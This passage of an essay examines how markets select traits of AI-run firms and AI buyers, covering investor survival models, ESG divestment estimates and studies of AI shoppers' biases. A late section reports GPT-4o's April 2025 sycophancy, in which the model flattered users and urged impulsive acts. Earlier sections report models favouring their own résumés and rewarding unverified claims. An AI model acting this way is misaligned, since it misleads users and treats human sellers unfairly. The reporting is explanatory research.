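Here β measures patience rather than selection on tails, and in this example it equals the fraction of wealth a trader reinvests. *I* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth, and is 0 for the informed trader and about 0.020 for the mistaken one. Any trader with a lower index than another eventually has almost nothing to spend. If the informed trader reinvests 95 percent each round and the mistaken one 98 percent, their indices are −0.051 and −0.040. The mistaken trader therefore ends up with almost all the wealth, and the price settles at the wrong odds.

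*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that only patience and beliefs affect which traders survive if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible outcome. How much a trader enjoys an extra dollar of consumption, or dislikes risk, makes no difference.

The result is reassuring for customers but less so for investors. The model has only one good, so customers fall behind because of how much they spend, not because they prefer music to cheap coffee. An investor who refuses to hold a profitable but stingy firm invests much like someone who wrongly expects that firm to do badly, and has to be more patient than other investors to keep up.

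The theory leaves other ways for tastes to survive. Blume and Easley show that the hypothesis fails when markets are incomplete, as real markets are, because attitudes to consumption and risk can then affect who survives. Growth can matter too. *The Market Organism* assumes that total resources stay within limits, while *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy the less risk-averse investor survives. *Preference Heterogeneity and the Long-Term Evolution of Consumption Shares* (Branger, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2016) reports that an investor with a small share of the economy can survive by saving more or by speculating. An investor with a taste for generous firms might therefore survive because of an unrelated trait, such as a willingness to take risks.

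Investors also copy one another. *Social contagion and the survival of diverse investment styles* (Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang, 2023) models people who are more likely to pass on their investment style after it has done well. Different styles can then coexist indefinitely. A taste for generous firms could spread to new investors after each good year faster than it impoverished the old ones.

In these models, investors' money moves between assets without changing them, but a firm can use the capital it attracts to improve. *Evolution in pecunia* lets an asset's dividends rise as investors put more money into it, which could make a popular choice more profitable. Even with this feedback, only one investment strategy is evolutionarily stable. People who back generous firms can't assume their money will make those firms pay as well as any other.

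### Investors who act on their tastes

Some investors accept lower returns. In *Why Do Investors Hold Socially Responsible Mutual Funds?*, Riedl and Smeets (2013) linked investors' account records to their survey answers and their behaviour in experiments with real money. People who held socially responsible funds expected to earn less from them than from conventional funds, and paid higher fees. Their concern for others explained their choices better than financial motives did, although some also wanted to be seen as responsible.

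When some investors shun a firm, those who remain can earn a higher return. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk reported in 2009 that pension funds and similar institutions held relatively little stock in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, and that these stocks had higher expected returns than comparable ones. Part of the extra return may have compensated investors for the risk of lawsuits. A pricing model by Zerbib distinguishes investors who want a higher return for holding firms they dislike from investors who exclude such firms altogether. Both groups can raise these firms' cost of capital.

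The size of the effect is in dispute. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports an estimate by the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen that divestment changes the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or about $4,400 more a year for a shunned firm with $100 million of capital. Socially conscious investing accounts for less than 2 percent of US stock market wealth and targets about a quarter of firms. The shares of "clean" and "dirty" firms also tend to rise and fall together, so other investors need little incentive to swap one group for the other.

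Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that even a much larger estimate of socially conscious investing, from a trade group that promotes it, implies an effect of only 8 basis points. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes a 2019 study that found a much larger effect. Firms that scored one standard deviation lower on environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or nearly 1.6 percentage points a year. This is an association across firms, so it doesn't show that investors' disapproval caused the whole difference.

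The gap in returns puts pressure on a shunned firm, and it is also the return that investors give up by shunning it. The table applies each estimate to the two funds, keeping the less choosy fund's return at 6 percent.

| Yearly gap in returns | Extra cost to a firm with $100 million of capital | Choosier fund's share after 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0044 points | $4,400 | 49.9% |
| 0.08 points | $80,000 | 48.7% |
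| 1 point | $1 million | 34% |
| 1.56 points | $1.56 million | 26% |

If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, investors can keep their tastes indefinitely, but firms have little reason to respond to them. If those tastes instead create a gap in the cost of capital large enough to change what firms do, the investors who hold them will gradually lose influence.

*Stochastic Social Preferences* (Dangl, Halling and colleagues, 2025) offers a way out of this dilemma. In its model, investors dislike holding shares in polluting firms, and those firms can pay to adopt a green technology. When the dislike grows strong enough, more firms convert. Polluting firms' shares lose value, but the growing supply of green shares lowers their price too. A small gap in the cost of capital between green and polluting firms can therefore mean that investors' preferences have already led many firms to convert.

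Owners of AI-run firms could respond especially fast, because rewriting an AI manager's instructions is much cheaper than rebuilding a factory. They could reverse the change just as fast, whereas conversion is permanent in the main version of Dangl and colleagues' model.

Investors' tastes also change unpredictably, which gives firms a reason to wait. Suppose a chain could redesign its shops for $10 million, and investors' current enthusiasm would add $11 million to its value. Redesigning now gains the chain $1 million. But by next year, the redesign is equally likely to be worth $16 million or $6 million. If the chain waits and redesigns only if the value rises, it gains $6 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $3 million. Dangl and colleagues find that this kind of uncertainty delays the move to green technology, especially if investors care less about it when the economy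 is weak.

Their example of fickle tastes is a net withdrawal of $24 billion from global climate funds in the first nine months of 2024. The research firm Morningstar attributed it partly to growing opposition to ESG investing.

Investors can also try to change a firm they already own. *A review on ESG investing* (2023) finds mixed evidence on whether ESG investments perform better or worse than others, but strong evidence that their investors can do good through engagement, which includes talking to managers and voting. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise recommend buying shares and using the rights that come with them. This is partner control, and it suits AI-run firms well because shareholders could vote on the text of the firm's instructions, rather than persuade a human manager to be more generous and hope the new attitude lasts.

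### What customers pay for ethical products

Many shoppers say they would pay more for ethical products, but their purchases are better evidence of whether they will. In a field experiment published in 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira put Fair Trade labels on coffee in an American grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular coffees were almost 10 percent higher with the Fair Trade label than with a neutral one. When the researchers then raised the prices of the labelled coffees, an 8 percent increase made little difference to sales of the more expensive coffee, but a 9 percent increase cut sales of the cheaper one by 30 percent.

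Fair Trade mainly benefits farmers, so the experiment suggests that some customers will reward a firm for treating other people well. But price can quickly outweigh that preference, as revenue from the cheaper coffee would have fallen by about 24 percent. AI-run firms that sell to bargain hunters might have to pay for generosity out of their margins.

The conditions also made choosing easy, because the labelled coffee stood beside competing coffees and shoppers did not have to investigate how anyone had treated the farmers. Customers would probably reward an AI-run firm's honesty less often if they had to read its records first.

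### Who can leave, and who has money

Even customers who are willing to pay for good treatment need somewhere else to go. Etienne, Rousset and colleagues (2014), in *How choosy should I be?*, modelled mate choice in which choosers gain only direct benefits, as most customers do. They found that relative searching time predicts how choosy animals evolve to be. Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, compares animals' search costs to transaction costs, the time and money people spend arranging a trade. Noë argues that if these costs are so high that neither partner can profitably switch, partner choice stops working and only partner control remains. Resident reef fish, which chase a cleaner that bites them, are already close to this position.

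Some organisms choose well without much searching. A bean plant lets many bacteria into its roots and later expels those that supply too little nitrogen. The luminous bacteria that the bobtail squid needs make up less than 0.1 percent of those in seawater, so the squid releases a poison to which those bacteria have an antidote. Noë describes a comparison between this poison and an entrance fee that employers charge new recruits, which a skilled worker soon earns back but a poor one does not. A retailer could give each of a hundred AI-run suppliers a small trial order and keep the best ten, or charge a joining fee that only suppliers expecting to stay would pay.

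Leaving a supplier can cost more than finding a new one. Suppose a small company would have to spend $2,000 to move its accounts from one AI bookkeeper to another. If it plans 40 months ahead, the new bookkeeper has to be worth at least $50 a month more than the old one to recover that cost. If the two start out equally good, the old one's service can therefore lose almost $50 of its monthly value before the company has a reason to leave. AI could reduce the cost of switching if a new bookkeeper can import ten years of records in an afternoon. It could also increase the cost if the old one has learned a lot about the company that isn't in any file.

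Customers can have less choice than the number of sellers suggests if one company owns several of them. In the earlier example, every café in a town made $8 a sale with generous refunds and $10 without them, so a café earned less by dropping refunds if more than 20 percent of its sales went elsewhere. Now suppose one company owns ten of the town's 20 cafés and drops refunds at one of them. If the customers who leave spread evenly over the other 19 cafés, 9 out of every 19 go to another of the company's cafés, where it still makes $8 a sale. The company then earns less only if the first café loses more than about 32 percent of its sales.

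Firms can also stop choosing partners. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist partly because arranging every task through the market costs too much. An AI-run firm that found supplier searches expensive might do its own accounting, design and delivery. Its accounting unit would then not have to attract clients, although the firm as a whole would still need customers.

Customers need money, and most people get theirs from work. Employee pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income, and that share could fall as AI does more of the work.

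The other half includes some taxes and an allowance for equipment that wears out, as well as profits, interest and rent, much of which reaches people directly or through their pensions. But capital is owned much less equally than wages are earned. Suppose $1 million a year that used to pay 20 workers now goes to one shareholder. The workers might have spent $20,000 of it in cafés. The shareholder won't spend that much on coffee and will probably reinvest most of the money. Customers can indulge their tastes every year without losing influence, but an investor who accepts lower returns to do so has less to invest each following year, and the loss compounds.

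## What AI buyers prefer when they choose between sellers

People with money to spend may still let an AI buyer choose for them. Firms would then compete to be chosen by the AI, and generosity, play or beauty would bring in business only if the AI responded to them. Researchers have begun to measure what AI buyers respond to by showing language models several products, changing one detail at a time and recording what the models pick.

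### A taste for model-written text

An AI-run firm will probably have a language model write its advertisements. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether this gives a seller an advantage when the buyer is also a language model. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of features. The models then wrote from the product's title and that list, so they were given no extra facts.

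The same five models acted as buyers. Each saw a human-written and a model-written description of the same item and had to recommend one. In the study's earlier version, *AI AI Bias* (2024), the researchers told the model in the prompt that a client wanted a decision, so it had to choose even if the products were practically identical. They showed every pair in both orders because many models favour whichever option comes first.

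A model might write better descriptions, which any sensible buyer would prefer. Laurito and colleagues therefore asked 13 research assistants to make the same choices without knowing who had written each description, and counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeded the assistants'.

| Item described | Model that wrote the rival version | People choosing the model's version | AI buyers choosing it |
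|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The product results give the clearest evidence that AI buyers and people have different tastes, since people usually preferred the human-written description and AI buyers usually preferred the AI-written one. The film results are harder to interpret because the models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, so the human and AI versions could contain different facts.

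The human comparison is also small, with only six assistants judging each set of texts, and they were not shopping for themselves. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, agreed with critics that larger and more varied groups should repeat the comparison. They suggested that the models' preference might be a halo effect, in which a familiar style makes the product seem better. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so the percentages may not hold for current AI buyers.

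If these preferences did hold, a fairly small share of AI buyers could change how shops write their product descriptions. Suppose a shop can use a description of a lamp written by its owner or one written by GPT-4. Buyers choose the GPT-4 version 36 percent of the time when they are all people and 89 percent of the time when they are all AI systems. It is chosen more than half the time once AI systems make about 26 percent of the choices. The shop would then do better with the GPT-4 version, although most of its human customers would prefer the owner's.

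Laurito and colleagues call the price of good AI writing help a "gate tax" because sellers would have to pay it to get past AI buyers. Once every seller had paid, none would have an advantage, much like Noë and Hammerstein's shadowbirds after they had all grown long tails.

### Whether models favour their own writing

A feedback loop between AI sellers' style and AI buyers' taste would be most likely if each model favoured its own writing. Laurito and colleagues' data can be used to test whether models do this, because the same five models did the writing and the choosing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the models' choices to look for an own-model premium, meaning any extra preference a buyer has for text by its own model.

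Some models write descriptions that every buyer likes, and some buyers favour model-written text whoever wrote it. Żatuchin separated these effects from the premium with a simple equation:

share choosing the model's text = average + writer's effect + buyer's effect + *γ*

The own-model premium, *γ* (gamma), applies only when the writer and the buyer are the same model. For products, buyers chose the model-written description 78.8 percent of the time when their own model wrote it and 77.5 percent when another model did, so *γ* was 1.3 percentage points.

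Żatuchin tested the small premium on products by shuffling the labels that matched each buyer to the writer that was the same model. Of the 120 possible arrangements of the five buyers, 29 gave a premium at least as large (*p* = 0.24), so the premium could easily be due to chance.

| Items | Own-model premium, in percentage points | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Products | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Papers | −1.0 | 0.74 |
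| Films | +5.4 | 0.07 |
| All three together | +1.9 | 0.14 |

A premium of 1.9 percentage points means a buyer would choose its own model's text about 19 more times per 1,000 comparisons with human text. The analysis had a 97 percent chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. By comparison, AI buyers chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

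The order of the options can also create a false impression of bias. Llama 3.1, one of the five models, at first seemed biased against its own product descriptions, but 72 percent of those choices depended on the order. When Żatuchin counted only the products for which the model had picked the same description in both orders, the apparent bias disappeared.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so whether AI buyers share the same preferences matters to the business. If they do, a brand needs only one AI-friendly description. The counts behind the analysis are public, so others can repeat it.

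*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from an experiment on answering questions. Models received two short passages with each question, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model, and only one of the two led to the right answer. When the Wikipedia passage led to the right answer and the model had written the other passage itself, no model answered correctly more than about 22 percent of the time. Żatuchin applied the same test to the results for four models and found a premium of 0.148, with *p* = 0.04.

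Tan and colleagues' index runs from −1, for always following Wikipedia, to 1, for always following the model-written passage. Nearly every answer followed one passage or the other, so a difference of 0.148 on this scale is about 7 percentage points. The premium is therefore roughly four times the 1.9 points in Laurito and colleagues' data. Comparing 0.148 directly with 0.019 would make it look almost eight times as large, because the scales differ.

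Even this preference may come from a passage's content rather than its style. A passage a model writes about a question usually repeats the answer the model would give without it, so the test cannot separate the two effects. The models also favoured passages by closely related models, such as another version of Llama, almost as much as their own.

Job applications provide stronger evidence of favouritism. According to the original abstract of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models consistently preferred résumés they had written over those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The bias was especially strong against human-written résumés, ranging from 68 to 88 percent across the models.

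This experiment may be a better guide to trade among AI-run firms than Laurito and colleagues' study, in which every choice was between a model's writing and a person's. If most sellers use language models, buyers will mostly choose between texts by different models, which is the comparison this experiment makes.

Other research on whether AI judges favour their own answers is mixed. In one study of 20 judges, included in Żatuchin's review, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. In other studies the review lists, judges favoured answers from their own model family by about 3 to 12 percentage points.

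### Consequences for preference–trait covariance

These results help show whether AI buyers' preferences and AI sellers' traits could escalate together. If each model preferred its own style, copying a playful agency's AI system would spread both the playful style and the preference for it, creating a positive covariance between preference and trait.

If every model instead prefers the same style, replacing one model with another changes how proposals read but hardly changes what buyers prefer. The covariance is then close to zero because preferences barely vary. Sellers will still adapt to the shared preference, but they should stop once they reach the style buyers prefer most. Żatuchin's result fits this case better, though the résumé experiment suggests that some covariance between models may exist.

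Differences between people and AI systems may produce a much larger covariance between writing style and preference. When an AI system replaces a human manager who both buys and sells, the market gains a seller that writes like a model and a buyer that prefers such writing, and it loses a person who wrote and chose differently. Model-written pitches and the preference for them therefore become more common together, even if no model favours its own writing over another model's.

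Laurito and colleagues warn that, as a result, AI-run firms might gradually trade mostly with one another. A person running a small bakery could lose orders from AI-run cafés because of how the bakery describes its bread. The spread of AI-run firms would slow as fewer human managers were left to replace, so it need not lead to ever more extreme writing, but human-run firms might have lost much of their business by then.

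### Position, badges and ratings

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test what else attracts an AI buyer. Each page showed eight similar products, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. They prompted an AI shopper to buy whichever would suit a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges to measure how much each affected the choice.

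They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. Their analysis gives each product *j* a score, *U<sub>j</sub>*, and assumes that

chance of choosing product *j* = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / sum of exp(*U*) for all eight products

If a badge adds *β* to a product's score, it multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by exp(*β*). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10 percent chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises its chance to 24 percent. The table shows how four changes would affect such a product.

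| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the far left column, Claude the middle and Gemini the right. Position still affected the models' choices when the researchers told them to ignore it or gave them a plain list instead of a web page.

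Human tastes could influence AI buyers through ratings. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, a seller could charge Claude about a third more, or GPT-4.1 about two-thirds more, without becoming less likely to be chosen. Suppose a café's playful service raises its average rating from 4.5 to 4.6. An AI buyer that responded to ratings the same way would favor the café even if the buyer had no taste for play itself. Ratings would carry human tastes in this way only as long as the reviews were written by people who had been to the café and the café couldn't fake them.

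AI buyers can also miss small differences. In a separate test, the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose that product in 29 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15 percent. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes, so a firm may gain nothing from being slightly more generous than its rivals but is harder to overlook if it is much more generous.

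If one AI model shopped for a million people, the market could also support a narrower range of products. Claude chose one fitness watch 45 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the other two models, and some stapler brands got no purchases. Human shoppers have varied tastes, so an unusual product can usually find a buyer, but a single model might never choose it. The AI shoppers in this test had only general instructions, and their choices would probably vary more if users described their own tastes.

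Sellers can adapt to these preferences, but an update to the buyer's model can change them without warning. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row and the finished version favoured the top one, which moved sales between products. An AI-run shop could therefore lose much of its business overnight, even if neither the shop nor the people it serves had changed. Peacocks probably don't face such sudden changes, since a tail that suited last year's peahens would probably still do well this year.

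Allouah and colleagues also had another AI model rewrite the description of one product per category to appeal to the AI shoppers, without inventing any features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but about a quarter raised market share by 9 to 24 points. The model made only one attempt per product, whereas a system like Skyfall's Steve could keep trying new versions and reuse whichever sold most.

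### What a sales claim is worth in money

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the strength of a claim by raising the price of the product that carried it until an AI buyer chose that product only half the time. They call the price increase the claim's price equivalent. Counting choices doesn't show how strong a claim is once the buyer almost always chooses the product that carries it. Their main experiment had 113,472 trials.

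One of their tests used pairs of headphones with matching prices, ratings and specifications. In each trial, one pair carried the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." The researchers put the sentence on each product equally often and listed the product carrying it first in half of the trials. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the sentence in all 144 trials. The researchers then made the headphones with the sentence 2 percent more expensive, then 4, and so on up to 26 percent.

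GPT-4o chose the best-seller more than half the time at the 12 percent step and less than half the time at the 18 percent step. The researchers drew a straight line between the two results and estimated that it would choose the best-seller half the time at 12.9 percent. On headphones that cost $130, the sentence was therefore worth about $17.

A sentence about a serial number printed on the housing also won almost every trial at equal prices, but its price equivalent was only 2 percent. Six of the claims in the headphone tests won at least 95 percent of trials at equal prices, yet their price equivalents ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Counting wins alone would have hidden this difference.

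The wording of a fact can change how much an AI buyer will pay. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" gives the same information as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", but GPT-4o would pay 22.3 percent more for headphones with the first sentence. Relevance also mattered, as a recommendation from audio experts raised the price it would pay by 19.8 percent for headphones but only 1.9 percent for a coffee machine.

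The same claims had very different price equivalents for different AI buyers:

| AI buyer | Chosen by over 10,000 customers | Chosen by over 100,000 customers | Recommended by audio experts | 9 out of 10 buyers keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
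| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran most of these tests in July 2026, when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were already old. Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models. In September, the researchers separately tested Jev, a newer kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text.

A buyer with a low price equivalent isn't necessarily sceptical, because the price equivalent is roughly a claim's appeal divided by the buyer's sensitivity to price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose products that experts recommended when prices were equal, but it switched as soon as those products cost slightly more. Amazon's Nova Micro often kept choosing the products with the strongest claims even after those products' prices had more than doubled. It also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 percent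 of the time when their prices differed by 10 percent, so price seems to have had little effect on its choices.

A true best-seller claim is useful information, and a person might reasonably pay more because of it. Buecheler and colleagues did not test people on the same choices, so they cannot say how much of the extra payment was a mistake. The preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is better evidence of a mistake, because both products had the same return rate.

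Claims like these could stop buyers from rewarding generous sellers. Suppose two shops sell the same $130 headphones, and one spends $13 per sale on generous refunds. If a GPT-4o buyer ignores refunds, the stingy shop can add a best-seller claim, charge up to $17 more, and still win at least half the sales. The generous shop might have to give up its refunds to compete on price.

The generous shop could also make the claim, if it was true. If every shop made it, the claim would no longer help the buyer choose between them. But a false claim is as easy to write as a true one, so an AI buyer that doesn't check such claims rewards dishonest sellers as readily as popular ones. A developer could reduce this problem by letting the buyer look up sales records or asking it to ignore claims it can't verify.

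### Fast replies and paid rankings

An AI buyer may also favour sellers for reasons unrelated to the product or its description. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a study of Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market for AI agents. Shopping agents in the study tended to accept the first proposal they received, and replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. In such a market, selection would favour quick sellers, and a firm that took time to understand what a customer needed would lose sales.

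Online marketplaces can profit from an AI buyer's preference for top-ranked products by selling the top places. Affonso simulated a marketplace with six sellers and one AI buyer that favoured highly ranked products. The marketplace learned by trial and error how much its rankings should depend on quality and how much on sellers' payments. Sellers learned how much to pay and how persuasively to write. Affonso measured how well consumers did by subtracting the price from the quality of what they received.

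| Who learned to exploit the buyer | Change for consumers |
|---|---|
| Marketplace only | 27.0% worse |
| Sellers only | 9.6% better |
| Both | 37.1% worse |

Persuasive writing did no harm when the marketplace ranked products by quality. Sellers of better products made more money on each sale, so they could spend more on their descriptions, which attracted the buyer to those products. Sellers' strategies still helped consumers when payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking. Among the mixes of quality and payments that Affonso tested, these strategies did harm only when the marketplace ranked products by payments alone. The seller of a poor product could then buy a prominent place and use persuasive text to win more sales from it. This could happen without any agreement between the marketplace and the sellers, because each was responding to its own profits.

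The buyer in this simulation is a formula, not a language model, and it gives quality very little weight. If all products had equally good positions, it would be only about 5 percent more likely to choose the best product than the worst. The AI shoppers that Allouah and colleagues tested gave ratings much more weight than this formula gives quality. For Claude Sonnet 4, an extra quarter of a star raised a product's chance of being chosen as much as a move to the top row did. If ratings reflect quality, the simulation probably exaggerates the harm. However, Affonso found that the marketplace and the sellers still made each other's effects worse when the buyer gave quality three times as much weight.

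When Affonso replaced the biased buyer with one that judged only quality and price, this extra harm almost disappeared. A real AI buyer could reduce its position bias by looking at the same products in several orders, which would take a person much longer. If its choice changed with the order, it would need another way to decide. In the runs of Laurito and colleagues' experiments that recorded position, order typically decided the choice for about 40 percent of the items.

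### How an AI investor might copy people

AI systems that choose investments also have to decide how much risk to accept. They may learn this partly from reports of what people do, even when that behavior is irrational. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with two outdated models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. They told the models about two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas.

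The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other. When the fixed sum was also 10, the models followed people's preference in 37.5 percent of runs, taking the fixed sum only if it was in the popular currency. When the fixed sum was 5, they did so in 17 percent of runs, even though taking it meant giving up half of the expected winnings.

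The researchers then reversed the amounts and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice is not evidence of which currency people like, because anyone would take the larger sum. The models still favoured the Tenit about as strongly as before. An AI investor with the same tendency might treat a firm's rapid growth as evidence of quality even if customers came only because the firm was selling below cost.

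Another test measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. After reading the abstract of a study that reported strong loss aversion in people, GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.79 times as heavily as gains. After reading one that reported almost none, the ratio was about 1.04. The prompt told the model to use only the information in the abstract, so its answers may reflect that instruction rather than a preference of its own.

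If an AI investor's caution did depend this much on what it had read, unusual firms could gain or lose funding for reasons unrelated to their merits. Suppose a chain of playful cafés is equally likely to earn an investor $150,000 or lose it $100,000, an average gain of $25,000. Two investors with no opinion about play could still decide differently. One that weights losses 1.04 times as heavily as gains would accept, because it needs a possible gain of only $104,000. One that weights losses 1.79 times as heavily would need $179,000 and would refuse.

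### Inherited habits or a separate taste

AI buyers may have inherited human habits from the text they learned from. People also trust best-sellers, experts and the top of a list, and Allouah and colleagues' AI shoppers were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers are to the prices of individual brands. Developers may be able to correct such habits. When Yechiam and Tarabeih asked GPT-4o about all of their lotteries together, other people's reported behaviour influenced it only where copying them did not reduce its expected winnings. Allouah and colleagues also found that newer models followed instructions about budget, colour and brand better than older ones did.

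The other reading is that AI buyers are developing preferences of their own. People didn't share the models' strong preference for model-written product descriptions. "Only a few left in stock" is a classic way to hurry human shoppers, but it was worth at most a 2 percent price difference to the models whose results Buecheler and colleagues could compare. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose products with that warning only 19 percent of the time. Żatuchin cites research in which AI judges gave higher scores to text whose wording they found more predictable, whoever had written it. That preference could come from how language models process text, even if no human reader shares it.

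AI buyers seem to have inherited their response to reviews and experts from people, but their preference for model-written product descriptions seems to have a separate origin. An inherited preference could also become separate if developers train new AI buyers on records of what earlier ones bought, because it could grow stronger each time without further human influence.

Training could also correct a separate taste, provided somebody measures it and wants to remove it. Users can stop using an AI buyer if they notice its bad choices, but a developer that earns a commission from sellers has less reason to correct those choices.

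Sellers are likely to change their product descriptions before they change how they behave. A shop can rewrite every description within an hour of a model update, but earning a reputation for generous refunds takes months. If AI buyers' preferences keep changing, building a costly trait to suit one model would be a poor investment. Good ratings are a safer investment because all three models that Allouah and colleagues tested favored them.

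Developers could strengthen that connection by training AI buyers on how satisfied people are some time after a purchase, rather than on what people or other AI systems chose. An AI buyer might then learn that a user enjoys playful cafés even if the user never asks for one. It would also learn any tastes that sellers had given the user.

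## Whether people's own preferences hold steady when AI sellers court them

Training AI buyers on people's satisfaction after a purchase helps only if satisfaction is a good guide to what people want. The same condition applies when people choose for themselves. They may reward a firm for something they would reject if they thought about it, and a firm that works every day to please its customers may also change what pleases them.

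Suppose a café's AI waiter compliments everyone who orders cake. A customer may buy a slice she didn't want, in which case the waiter has swayed one choice. She may discover that the cake is good and order it again, in which case she has learned about the cake but her taste hasn't changed. Or she may get so used to compliments that other cafés start to seem cold. Only this last case is preference drift, and it is directed because the compliments push her taste one way.

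AI-run cafés are too rare to provide much evidence about this, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and developers adjust them to suit users. The chatbot market is therefore the closest observed case of people selecting the traits of AI systems. Charm may matter more there than it would in a café, because manner is a large part of what a chatbot offers, while café customers also care about the coffee.

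### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024. An update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

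Users' ratings helped cause this sycophancy. During training, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how users' ratings, though a useful signal, can favor flattery when they are given more weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

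Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' reaction. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

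OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. People can enjoy each compliment and still come to distrust someone who keeps giving them.

Wider use exposed the problem within three days, which people who expect customers to correct bad sellers can cite as evidence. But OpenAI caught it by going against what its users' ratings and trial use had suggested, and it has since committed to blocking a release on its testers' judgement even when users like the new version. In Darwin's terms, this is methodical selection, because the developer has a result in mind and doesn't just keep whatever proves popular.

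### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the old model available to paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company used their feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth.

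OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, some of whom were trying to recreate the model on their own computers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also attribute further changes of tone in a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to user feedback.

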